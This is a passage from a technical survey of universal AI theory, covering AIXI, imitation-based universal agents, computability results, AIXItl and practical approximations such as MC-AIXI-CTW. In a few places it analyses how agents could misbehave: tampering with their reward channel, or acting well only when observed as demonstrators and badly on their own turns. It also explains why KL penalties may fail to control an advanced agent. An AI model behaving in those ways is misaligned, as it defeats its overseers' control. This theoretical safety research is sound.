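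Even if the policies did converge, the conclusion would not follow, because the maximum in the variational formula is over the model $q$. Improving $q$ describes a fixed policy's behaviour more accurately, but does not make that policy choose actions or places with more empowerment. The derivation also uses the same formula for the probability of an action before its outcome is known and its probability given the outcome. For a single step, this makes the two probabilities identical, so the information term $I$ is 0.

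A simple case contradicts the claim. Suppose AIXI knows that staying in the room with eight doors gives a reward of 0.5 per step, that every place behind the doors also gives 0.5, and that the corridor gives 0.6. It goes to the corridor and stays there, although this reduces its empowerment from 3 bits to 0. If the corridor also gave 0.5, AIXI would have no preference between the room and the corridor.

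Hayashi and Takahashi also claim that AIXI's decision rule is equivalent to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to minimize expected free energy. In Kiefer's account, expected free energy falls when the agent expects to observe what it prefers and when it expects to gain information about hidden states. By contrast, AIXI values information only to the extent that it leads to reward.

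The information term in active inference works like the exploration bonus described earlier. In the example of the lever and the button, an agent that considers only the next reward presses the button, because its expected reward is 0.44 and the lever's is 0.41. An active-inference agent whose preferences increase one for one with reward adds the lever's expected information gain of 0.12 nats, so it scores the lever at 0.53 and pulls it.

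A designer can make an agent value empowerment by adding each situation's channel capacity to its reward. Such an agent would choose the room over the corridor if the bonus were large enough. For AIXI, the known reasons to seek power are instrumental. Open options are valuable when AIXI does not yet know which will lead to reward, and control over its reward channel is valuable if AIXI can keep that control.

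## Learning to act by imitation instead of reward

Self-AIXI and AIQI still need a reward to maximize. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) constructs a universal agent that learns by imitation instead. The agent predicts which action would come next in the interaction and takes that action. It has no utility function, discount factor or reward to maximize, and it does not plan. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation (General Audience Summary)* (Ortega, 2026) gives the example of an apprentice cook, who usually gets no score after each step. The apprentice watches what the chef does and, when the chef steps back, does what the chef would have done.

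### Programs that generate both sides

AIXI's hypotheses read the agent's actions as input and print percepts. An imitator also has to learn what to do, so each of Ortega's hypotheses is a program $p$ that generates the whole interaction, actions included. It gives a probability $\nu_p(a \mid h)$ to each action after a history $h$, and a probability $\nu_p(e \mid ha)$ to each percept that may follow. Shorter programs again get more prior weight. The weights and the agent's policy are

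$$w(p \mid h_{<t}) \propto w(p)\prod_{k<t}\nu_p(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k), \qquad \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_p w(p \mid h_{<t})\,\nu_p(a_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

If a program that always stirs has weight 0.7 and one that stirs half the time has weight 0.3, the agent stirs with probability 0.85. It can also draw one program according to the weights and act as that program would, much as in Thompson sampling. Ortega and Daniel Braun developed an earlier version, the Bayesian control rule. Unlike the new agent, it typically paired each environment with the best policy for it, so the designer still had to supply an objective.

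Ortega's class is smaller than the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures because a program must be able to approximate every one-step probability from below, not just the probabilities of whole strings. A one-step probability is the ratio of two string probabilities, so its estimate can fall when the estimate of the denominator rises. The class still contains every computable measure, and the main theorem only concerns worlds described by computable measures.

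### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

The formula for the weights contains the probabilities of percepts but not of actions, so correctly predicting the agent's actions does not increase a program's weight. In causal inference terms, the agent's action is an intervention, because the agent sets its value instead of observing it.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong when an agent that imitates an expert treats its own choices as evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The agent has learned how the expert behaves but can't see where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and chooses at random. Suppose it picks box 1. The expert would pick box 1 only if the prize were there, so the agent becomes certain that the prize is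 in box 1 before looking inside. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was in box 2.

Later percepts may not correct such an error. In another of their examples, the best of five levers gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent pulls lever 3 and gets no reward. This failure is three times as likely if some other lever is the best. But the expert would pull lever 3 six times as often if it were the best, so an agent that counts its own pull as evidence doubles the odds that lever 3, rather than any given other lever, is the best.

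| Failed pulls of lever 3 | Belief that it is best, own pulls counted | Belief that it is best, own pulls ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Ortega and colleagues report three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of agent. Two of the three agents that counted their own pulls settled on a wrong lever. One of them pulled lever 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that lever paid only five times. All three agents that ignored their own pulls were mostly pulling the best lever by the end. Six short runs are only an illustration, but they agree with the calculation.

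The error disappears if the agent can see everything the expert sees, and it is small if the percepts are very informative. AIXI can't make this error, because its hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions. Self-AIXI updates on its own actions, but they change only its beliefs about its policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes the opposite view and treats an agent's actions as evidence about the world, since its choice can reveal what a copy of it will do. The two-box example does not refute this, because the false belief there arises from hypotheses that describe the agent as an expert who knows where the prize is. A hypothesis that correctly described the agent as choosing blindly would give its choice a probability of 1/2 wherever the prize was, so the choice would not change any beliefs. Ortega's rule works even if the agent has no accurate model of itself, but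 it discards whatever the agent's choices could reveal about its copies.

### A coin flip decides who acts

The rule can prevent the agent from learning which action to take. Suppose two programs predict the same percepts, but one adds salt where the other adds sugar. Percepts can't distinguish the programs, and the agent's own actions don't count as evidence, so the programs' relative weights don't change while the agent makes every choice. It can learn which to add only if somebody else sometimes chooses.

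In Ortega's construction, the agent and the world therefore write into one shared stream of symbols. Whenever an action is due, a coin flip decides who writes it. If the world writes it, the agent receives the action as part of a percept, and the action is a demonstration that counts as evidence. If the agent writes it, the *counterfactual target action* is the action the world would have written instead. The agent never sees this target, but the theorem measures the agent's mistakes against it.

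The agent has to write with probability $\rho$, which may depend on the history the agent can see. Given that history, the coin must be independent of what the world would write, and the agent must predict without knowing how the coin lands.

Let $D_t$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target's distribution from the agent's distribution on the agent's $t$-th turn. If the odds $\rho/(1-\rho)$ never exceed a number $r$, then

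$$\sum_{t\ge 1}\mathbb{E}[D_t] \le r\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the program that generates the true world. The dominance bound limits the mixture's excess log-loss on everything the world writes, demonstrations included, to $\ln(1/w)$. The agent makes the same prediction whichever way the coin lands, so its expected divergence on its own turns equals its expected divergence on demonstrations multiplied by the odds.

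If $w = 2^{-10}$ and the coin is fair, the total is at most 6.93 nats over the agent's lifetime. If the world would always take one particular action, the agent is expected to take a different one at most 6.93 times. If the world acts at random, the expected number of turns on which the two distributions differ by more than 0.1 is at most 347. When the agent writes nine actions out of ten, these limits rise to about 62 and 3,100.

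A teacher can use this setup to teach any computable rule that maps prompts to responses. In Ortega's teaching schedule, every prompt keeps returning and new ones appear arbitrarily late. If each prompt has one correct response, an agent that makes only finitely many mistakes must eventually answer even new prompts correctly, which it can't do just by memorizing earlier answers.

### What the bound leaves open

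The theorem sets a fixed limit on mistakes only if the demonstrations never stop, because no finite $r$ exists if the agent's share of the turns approaches 100 percent. The weight $w$ also belongs to the program for the whole world, not just for the demonstrator. If that program is a million bits long, the limit with a fair coin is about 693,000 mistakes, even if the behaviour to be learned is simple.

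The condition on the coin can fail in two ways. The chef may step in because of a smell that the apprentice can't detect, in which case the demonstrations don't represent the cases left to the apprentice. Or the apprentice may be able to recognize from some cue that its turn has come. A program that cooks properly whenever the chef acts and burns the food whenever the apprentice acts would then fit every demonstration. Chat assistants are in this position because the text marks where their own reply begins.

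Ortega also assumes that the world's next output depends only on the stream so far, regardless of who wrote it. This seems to exclude the example of the expert with the two boxes, which motivates the rule about actions, because the prize is always inside the box when the expert opens it but only half the time when the agent opens the same box.

The theorem also doesn't cover the consequences of the agent's actions. It compares the agent with what the world would do next given the actual history. If the apprentice's first mistake sets the kitchen on fire, the apprentice is then compared with what the chef would do in a burning kitchen. Ortega states that the results guarantee neither high reward nor safety.

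### An imitator that asks when unsure

An earlier imitator has a guarantee about events as well as actions. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known countable class, and allow any environment, including one that never restarts. Like Ortega's agent, their imitator does not learn from its own actions. It updates its prior over policies only on actions that the demonstrator chose, but it decides when to ask for a demonstration.

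At each step the imitator ranks the policies by their current weight. It keeps a policy for that step if the policy's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it, and lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability. Suppose it keeps two policies, which turn left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5 and otherwise turn right. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3, and lets the demonstrator choose with probability 0.2.

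Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often. With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w is now the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy, that policy always remains among those the imitator treats as plausible. In that case, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's. If the environment responds the same way whoever acts, they also give an upper limit on the probability of any event under the imitator in terms of its probability under the demonstrator.

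In the simulation, the demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible policies. In 20 runs, it asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

The proved bounds are much weaker than this performance. With two actions, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound on an event's probability is below 1 only if the event has a probability below about $10^{-3456}$ under the demonstrator, even over a single step. The theorem therefore proves that such a guarantee is possible but does not give a usable number. Cohen and colleagues also consider it a weakness that the class must contain the demonstrator's true policy and that the designer must estimate that policy's weight to choose $\alpha$. Ortega's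 bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, but it requires demonstrations at a steady rate and does not limit the consequences of the agent's actions.

### The goal is in the demonstrations

Ortega describes reward as one kind of observation, alongside demonstrations, language and feedback, and this is correct for the agent. Rewards may appear in its percepts and it will learn to predict them, but it has no tendency to increase them. Suppose the demonstrator always presses a button that gives a reward of 0.44, while a nearby lever gives 0.8 on average. Even if the agent has learned both values, it presses the button, and this is not a mistake under the theorem. It pulls the lever only if the demonstrator would. If the demonstrator is a reward-maximizing program, the agent learns to act like one, and would tamper with its reward channel wherever that program would.

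An agent that learns by imitation gets its purpose from whoever or whatever produces the demonstrations. The designer no longer has to write a reward function, but has to make sure that the world demonstrates the intended behaviour. The agent aims to do what the world would do, good or bad. If one cook in ten burns the sauce, and nothing in the history shows which cook is at work, the agent learns to burn it one time in ten. Orseau's complaint that AIXI needs a teacher applies here too, because the imitator needs a teacher to supply actions instead of rewards. Tracing the demonstrator's purpose to natural selection or an earlier teacher still leaves open where that purpose first came from.

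Moving the problem from rewards to demonstrations can still make it easier, because people can often show what they can't score, such as how to apologize or merge into traffic. The demonstrations may also follow different rules in different contexts. Ortega proves that the agent can learn which rule applies in which context, so nobody has to compare all the rules on one scale. However, the agent has no standard of its own for recognizing a demonstrator's errors, and it explores only as much as the demonstrator would. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Ortega's paper.

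Developers of language models combine the two approaches by first training a model to predict human text, then training it further on reward, with a penalty for diverging from the original predictor. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (2025) proves that this penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent if the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy. Its experiment with a language model suggests that the result is relevant in practice, although the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure.

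The dominance bound shows one way the penalty can fail. Suppose the predictor gives a weight of $2^{-20}$ to a policy that has so far acted like the trusted person but will act differently from now on. If the predictor treats the agent's own actions as evidence, the total penalty for following that policy forever is at most 13.9 nats, because the predictor soon assigns high probability to the policy's actions. Under Ortega's rule, the agent's actions would leave the weight at $2^{-20}$, so each action that only this policy would take would add another 13.9 nats to the penalty.

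## What can be computed: from AIXI to programs that run

No program can compute AIXI's actions. A program can still approach some incomputable values by repeatedly revising its answer, but others can't be approached even this way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how incomputable AIXI and its variants are. Other researchers have simplified AIXI into programs that run on an ordinary computer.

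### Counting limits

No program can decide for every other program whether it halts. But a program can guess "no", run the other program, and change its guess to "yes" if that program halts. The guess is eventually right, although there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final. Such a question is limit computable, because the answer is the limit of the guesses as the running time grows.

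Deciding whether a program prints infinitely many symbols takes two nested limits, and no procedure can do it with only one. For a fixed number $n$, the inner limit determines whether the program ever prints at least $n$ symbols. The outer limit then takes $n$ to infinity. If the output is infinite, the answer is "yes" for every $n$. Otherwise, it changes to "no" at some point.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how many nested limits are needed to solve them. Computable problems, written $\Delta^0_1$, need none, while those in $\Delta^0_2$, $\Delta^0_3$ and $\Delta^0_4$ can be solved with one, two and three limits respectively. Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable ($\Delta^0_2$), because an ordinary computer can approach one limit but not two nested ones. A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm, which someone can stop at any moment to read its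 current answer.

The table gives Leike and Hutter's results, including those from their companion paper on Solomonoff induction and knowledge-seeking. An asterisk marks a lower bound that they prove only for some reference machines.

| What to compute | Limits that suffice | Limits proved necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ | 1, with estimates that only rise | 1 |
| Prediction with $M$, rescaled or not | 1 | 1 |
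| Prediction without the programs that fall silent | 2 | 2* |
| AIXI, recursive value, exact | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, recursive value, ε-optimal | 1 | 1* |
| AIXI, iterative value, exact | 3 | 2* |
| AIXI, iterative value, ε-optimal | 2 | 2* |
| Knowledge-seeking agents, exact | 2 | none proved |
| Knowledge-seeking agents, ε-optimal | 1 | none proved |
| Agent that knows a computable environment, exact | 1 | none proved |
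| Agent that knows a computable environment, ε-optimal | 0 | 0 |

The AIXI rows are for agents with an infinite discounted future, and the rows on knowledge-seeking agents are for agents with a finite lifetime. An agent is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible.

No program that halts can compute the actions of an exactly optimal AIXI, whatever the reference machine, so computing them takes at least one limit. Suppose such a program existed. An environment could then run it and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But this environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$, so AIXI would value deviating at $w$ or more. It would therefore deviate from its own policy, a contradiction.

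### Ties between actions

Exact optimality needs the extra limit because of ties. Suppose lever A is worth exactly 0.5, and a program's successive estimates for lever B are 0.6, 0.45, 0.52, 0.49 and so on, converging to 0.5 from alternating sides. A program that recommends the lever with the higher current estimate switches between the levers forever. If lever B were worth 0.51, the recommendation would eventually settle on B, but no finite number of estimates is enough to tell which case holds.

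A second limit solves the problem. For each $n$, the inner limit determines whether B's estimate stays at least $1/n$ ahead of A's from the $n$th estimate onward. The outer limit lets $n$ grow. If B is better, the answer is "yes" for all large enough $n$, and the agent takes B. If B is worse or equal, the answer is always "no", and the agent takes A.

An agent that tolerates a small loss doesn't need the second limit. It can keep its current recommendation until another action's estimate is ahead by, say, 0.001. The estimates converge, so they eventually vary by much less than 0.001 and the recommendation stops changing. Small losses add up, so at a discount factor of 0.9 an agent that loses up to 0.001 at every choice can lose up to 0.01 in total. Leike and Hutter note that the tolerance may also shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate, so the restriction is mild.

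Ties between values are a problem even for an agent that knows its environment. It can compute every value to any accuracy, so it can act near-optimally without taking a limit, but it can't confirm that two values are exactly equal. For AIXI with the recursive value, the table leaves open whether one limit is enough or two are needed. Leike and Hutter prove that one limit isn't enough for exact optimality in a specially built environment, but they don't prove this for AIXI's own mixture.

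For some reference machines, even an approximately optimal version of AIXI is incomputable. Leike and Hutter construct such a machine, which makes AIXI choose between two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. In AIXI's mixture, the values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of optimal must correctly determine whether the program halts.

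### Two definitions of value

AIXI's place in the table also depends on how its value treats environments that end. Hutter's 2005 book defined the value for an infinite future iteratively, as the limit of the expected reward over histories that reach step $m$ as $m$ grows. Rewards in a history that ends before step $m$ drop out of the sum, so only histories that last forever count in the limit. The recursive definition counts each reward when it arrives, even if the history ends later. The formula given earlier for AIXI is recursive, and Wyeth and Hutter's Choquet integral of the discounted rewards agrees with it.

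Leike and Hutter show the difference between the iterative and recursive values with two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of 0.01, then zeros forever. An agent that uses the recursive value chooses α, but one that uses the iterative value chooses β, because the iterative value doesn't count rewards from histories that end. The iterative agent therefore doesn't maximize expected reward.

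The recursive value is also easier to compute. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can raise the estimate but never lower it, and the same is true of finding more of the mixture's probability. Both calculations can therefore run together in a single limit. Under the iterative definition, looking further ahead can also lower the estimate, because a program that predicted reward may later stop producing output. The agent then needs one limit for the probabilities and another for how far ahead it looks.

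Solomonoff induction has the same difficulty. Removing every program that eventually stops printing would eliminate the semimeasure loss, but finding those programs requires determining whether a program prints forever, which takes two limits. For some reference machines, the resulting predictions are not limit computable. Solomonoff's rescaling also removes the loss and needs only one limit.

### A limit-computable agent that explores enough

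An ε-optimal AIXI still stops exploring too early. BayesExp explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal, but it follows policies that are exactly optimal. Leike and Hutter expect that this agent is not limit computable, so they replace its policies with approximately optimal ones. At step $t$, the new agent's information-seeking policy is optimal to within $\varepsilon_t/2$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the threshold for exploring, and its reward-seeking policy is optimal to within $2^{-t}$.

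The agent is limit computable. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the ratio of the effective horizon to the threshold grows more slowly than the agent's age. The same condition applies to BayesExp. At a discount factor of 0.9, a threshold of $1/\sqrt{t}$ meets this condition, and the ratio falls from 44 percent of the agent's age at step 10,000 to 6.6 percent at step 1,000,000.

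This is close to the best possible result, because no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all these environments. But nobody could use this agent in practice, because the guarantee applies to an agent that waits for the limit before every action. A robot has to act at some moment, and an anytime algorithm gives no measure of how far its current answer is from the final one.

### AIXItl: the best program that can prove its worth

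A real computer has limited time and memory. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers a mixture restricted to programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ units of time. An agent using this mixture would be computable, but it would still plan by searching the whole tree of futures. Hutter calls it practically useless because its performance is guaranteed only relative to other agents that plan by brute force. A chess program that plans this way in reasonable time plays very badly.

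His alternative, AIXItl, runs complete agents instead of models of the world. Each candidate program proposes an action and states how much reward it expects to earn. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest claim. A bad program could win simply by claiming too much, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never do so. Formally, the claim $w_k^p$ of program $p$ at step $k$ must always satisfy

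$$w_k^p \le V_\xi^p ,$$

where $V_\xi^p$ is the program's true value under the universal mixture. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Go through all strings of length $l_P$ and keep those that are valid proofs, in a fixed logical system, that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard any of these programs that is longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, run every remaining program for time $t$. If a program hasn't answered by then, set its claim to 0.
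4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

Suppose program A proposes going left with a claimed value of 0.4, and program B proposes going right with a claimed value of 0.6. Program C would get 0.8 by waiting, but it can justify a claim of only 0.3. AIXItl goes right because B's claim is the highest. Although $\xi$ is incomputable, there are programs that never claim more than their true value. A program can approximate the best value from below, stop after a fixed time and claim the value it has found so far. Given enough time, its claim gets arbitrarily close to AIXI's value.

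Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as every program that has at most $l$ bits, answers within time $t$ and can be proved honest in at most $l_P$ bits. This means that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as the other program's after every history. The theorem doesn't cover program C, whose behaviour is better than its claim, or honest programs whose honesty has no short proof or can't be proved at all.

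Switching between programs can also cause problems, because a program might steer the world into a situation that only it can handle and then lose control to another program that claims a higher expected reward. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

Each step takes time of the order $2^l \cdot t$, after a preparation time of the order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. Even with programs of only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, and a microsecond per program, one step could take about 40 quadrillion years. The preparation takes longer still, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Hutter mentions a related construction that avoids the factor $2^l$ but adds an even larger fixed computation time.

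AIXItl nevertheless shows that the ideal has a computable counterpart with a precise guarantee. If some short, fast program behaves intelligently and can prove what its behaviour is worth, AIXItl does at least as well by its own measure. The theorem does not show that such a program exists, and the main task in building an intelligent machine would be to find one without trying every program.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

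*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. This version, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's Bayesian mixture and its search through possible futures, but uses a form of each that requires much less computation. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of the most recent bits. That number can vary with the situation.

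At each leaf, the tree counts the bits that have followed that context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit a probability of

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being a 1. There are far too many trees to update separately. With a memory of at most five bits there are already 458,330, and the experiments used a memory of 32 to 96 bits. Context-tree weighting, a method from data compression, calculates the mixture over all of them exactly by updating only the nodes on one path. At each node above the maximum depth it averages two probabilities, one for stopping there and one for looking a bit further back:

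$$P_{\text{node}} = \tfrac12 P_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac12 P_{\text{left}}\,P_{\text{right}}.$$

The two halves repeated at every node amount to a prior that favours small trees, in place of the universal prior.

Suppose the memory is one bit and the sequence alternates between 1 and 0, starting after a 0. A tree with no memory gives the next eight bits a probability of about 0.0011, and a tree that uses the previous bit gives them about 0.075. The odds in favour of the second tree are therefore 70 to 1, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.89 that the bit after those eight is 1. To apply this method to an agent, Veness and colleagues write actions and percepts as bits and use the actions as context but do not count them.

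For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of considering all of them. In each simulation it picks actions, draws percepts from the mixture, and records the total reward. Once it has tried every action after a history $h$, it picks the one with the highest

$$\hat V(ha) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward so far after action $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $T$ counts the visits, and $C$ is a constant. With $C=1$, suppose the agent has tried one action 90 times for an average of 0.6 and another 10 times for an average of 0.4. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.08, so it tries the second action again. Beyond the part of the tree it has already built, the agent picks actions at random. With more and more simulations, the estimates converge to the expectimax values for the chosen number of steps.

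The smaller tests included two mazes where the agent received little or no information about its position, a 4-by-4 grid, tic-tac-toe against a random player, and a three-card form of poker. In the tiger game, the agent can listen to find out which of two doors hides a tiger before it opens one. In the extended version, it can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before opening a door. The last column gives the result of replacing the tree search with a simpler planner that compares the first actions without building a tree.

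| Task | Steps of learning | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
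| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are at or near the best possible. In poker, no strategy can average more than 1/18, or about 0.056, against this opponent. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where the researchers could run them. But the simpler planner did nearly as well on most tasks, so most of the success came from the learned model. Tree search mattered most in the extended tiger game, where a good plan has several steps in a fixed order.

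The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could observe only its immediate surroundings, nearby food and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its 96-bit memory covered fewer than four steps of the game.

The experiments don't test AIXI's way of exploring. While learning, the agent took random actions with a probability that started at 0.9 or higher and then declined, and the researchers measured its scores afterwards with exploration switched off. They had to add the random actions because planning to gain information helps only over a longer horizon than the 2 to 12 steps the search could cover. They also acknowledged that suffix trees could not handle real images or sound.

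MC-AIXI-CTW dates from the early years of practical reinforcement learning, a few years before neural networks learned to play Atari games directly from the screen. It is now used mainly as a point of comparison, including for Self-AIXI and for Kim and Lee's AIQI, though its tree search was also used in the gridworld experiments described earlier. Veness and colleagues also tried replacing the random actions in its simulations with predictions of the agent's own choices, which improved the results in the cheese maze. Self-AIXI is a later theory built on the same idea.

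### Neural networks trained on random programs

A newer approach trains a neural network to learn the universal mixture. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated training data by running random programs on a universal machine. Each sequence comes from a different program, and the network is never given the program. To keep its log-loss low, it has to weigh all the programs that could have produced the bits so far, as a Bayesian mixture does. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the bits it reads.

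Some programs never halt, so the researchers stopped each one after $s$ steps. They also limited its length to $L$ and its output to $n$ symbols. The result is a computable version of Solomonoff's prior that approaches the original from below as the three limits grow. Choosing programs uniformly at random would produce few interesting sequences. A different sampling rule produced 137 times as many. The researchers prove that such a rule still gives a universal prior under mild conditions, though for a different reference machine.

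The theory assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the mixture and learn it in training. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for data from a universal machine, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on data from random suffix trees, for which context-tree weighting gives the optimal predictions. The largest Transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older kind) matched these predictions on sequences of 256 symbols. Large Transformers trained on the universal-machine data also did well on other tasks. Larger networks performed better throughout.

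*From AGI to ASI* applies the same reasoning to language models. On this view, pretraining on internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources, and an agent also needs planning. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) instead fits a neural network to each visual puzzle separately, to approximate the puzzle's shortest possible description.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good prediction and compression are compatible with Solomonoff induction but do not show that a system approximates it. Any good predictor exploits frequent patterns. The digits of π look random to a method that only counts patterns, although a short program can generate them. A convincing test would therefore need sequences that have a short program but no visible statistical regularity. The suffix-tree test doesn't meet this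 standard, because counting can find the patterns in its sequences.

### What a small error can cost

Even a network that is very close to the ideal mixture on average can be far from it in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor $\rho$ whose expected log-loss on data from the mixture $\xi$ exceeds the minimum by at most $\eta$ bits in total. For an environment of prior weight $w$, they prove that the total expected squared error of $\rho$ is at most

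$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The corresponding bound for the exact mixture is $\ln(1/w)$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the difference is small for common environments and very large for rare ones.

| Prior weight of the environment | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 7 | 12 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 14 | 1,200 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 21 | 1.2 million |

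Li and Teng also show that the term $\eta/w$ is unavoidable. For example, an environment's output might always begin with a string that has a probability of only $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. Suppose the predictor is changed to treat the 1,048 bits after this string as coin flips. On average under the mixture, this adds at most 0.001 bits of loss, because the string almost never appears. But in the environment that always produces the string, the predictor makes 1,048 bad predictions, which alone add 524 to the total squared error. For the universal prior, the worst-case error grows in proportion to $2^{K(\mu)}$ instead of $K(\mu)$.

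The approximation does much better on average over all environments, weighted by the prior, where it adds an error of only order $\eta$. If the test environments are up to $C$ times as probable as in training, the added error is of order $\log C + C\eta$. Li and Teng see this as a reason to train on extra data from important but rare tasks, because that raises the weight of those tasks. They also warn that a predictor trained on a finite sample can have infinite expected log-loss if it gives unseen events a probability of 0.

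These results concern prediction, and the average-case guarantee is less reassuring for an agent, because a planner looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, which may be one the approximation overestimates. An error in a rare environment can therefore affect the agent's behaviour even if it hardly changes the average log-loss.

### Is an incomputable ideal useful?

Hutter defends the theory on the grounds that it reduces artificial intelligence to a computational problem. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess is trivial because a program can search the whole game, but driving a car is not, because someone first has to define what the program should compute. AIXI provides such a definition. Veness and colleagues compare it to the minimax principle in decision theory, which specifies what to aim for but not how to calculate it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded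 Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) likewise treats AIXI's incomputability as a reason to work on practical approximations.

The opposing view is that the theory leaves out the main problem. The difficulty in building a chess program is choosing good moves without searching the whole game. A machine with limited time has to decide which possibilities to consider and when to stop, and AIXI never has to. Hutter admits that the theory seems to have moved the problem of artificial intelligence to a different level.

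Encryption shows how much computing time the theory ignores. A simple program can decode a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used system, by finding the prime factors of the public key, so the message has a short description. Hutter points out that AIXI therefore needs very little data to learn to read such messages, although finding the factors may take an extremely long time. He regards this separation of learning speed from computing time as one of the theory's key insights.

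Whether a fast program could predict nearly as well is a question for complexity theory. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient sequence prediction is possible if a feasible algorithm can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. This condition is strong because secure encryption relies on short, fast programs whose output no feasible algorithm can distinguish from coin flips, and an algorithm that could estimate these lengths well would tell the two apart. So if secure encryption is possible, no fast predictor can find every pattern that a short, fast program produces.

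Hutter also raises the possibility that evolution has stored in human genes the results of an enormous computation, which no short general-purpose program could reproduce in reasonable time. In that case, a simple definition of intelligence would not lead to an efficient algorithm for it.

The approximations suggest that both views are partly right. AIXI guided the design of MC-AIXI-CTW, whose separate parts for learning and planning come from AIXI's formula. But the program runs fast because its hypotheses are suffix trees, for which an efficient method already existed. The theory gives no reason to expect the world to resemble a suffix tree. Sterkenburg's objection to approximations of Solomonoff induction also suggests that approximating the ideal is, by itself, little reason to favor a program.

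AIXI has been more useful for finding out what no agent can do than as a guide to building one. The proofs that AIXI stops exploring, or that a bad prior can control its behavior forever, don't depend on a shortage of computing power, so faster machines would not remove these failures. *From AGI to ASI* says that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and compares it to thermodynamics, which is not a direct guide to building a modern combustion engine.
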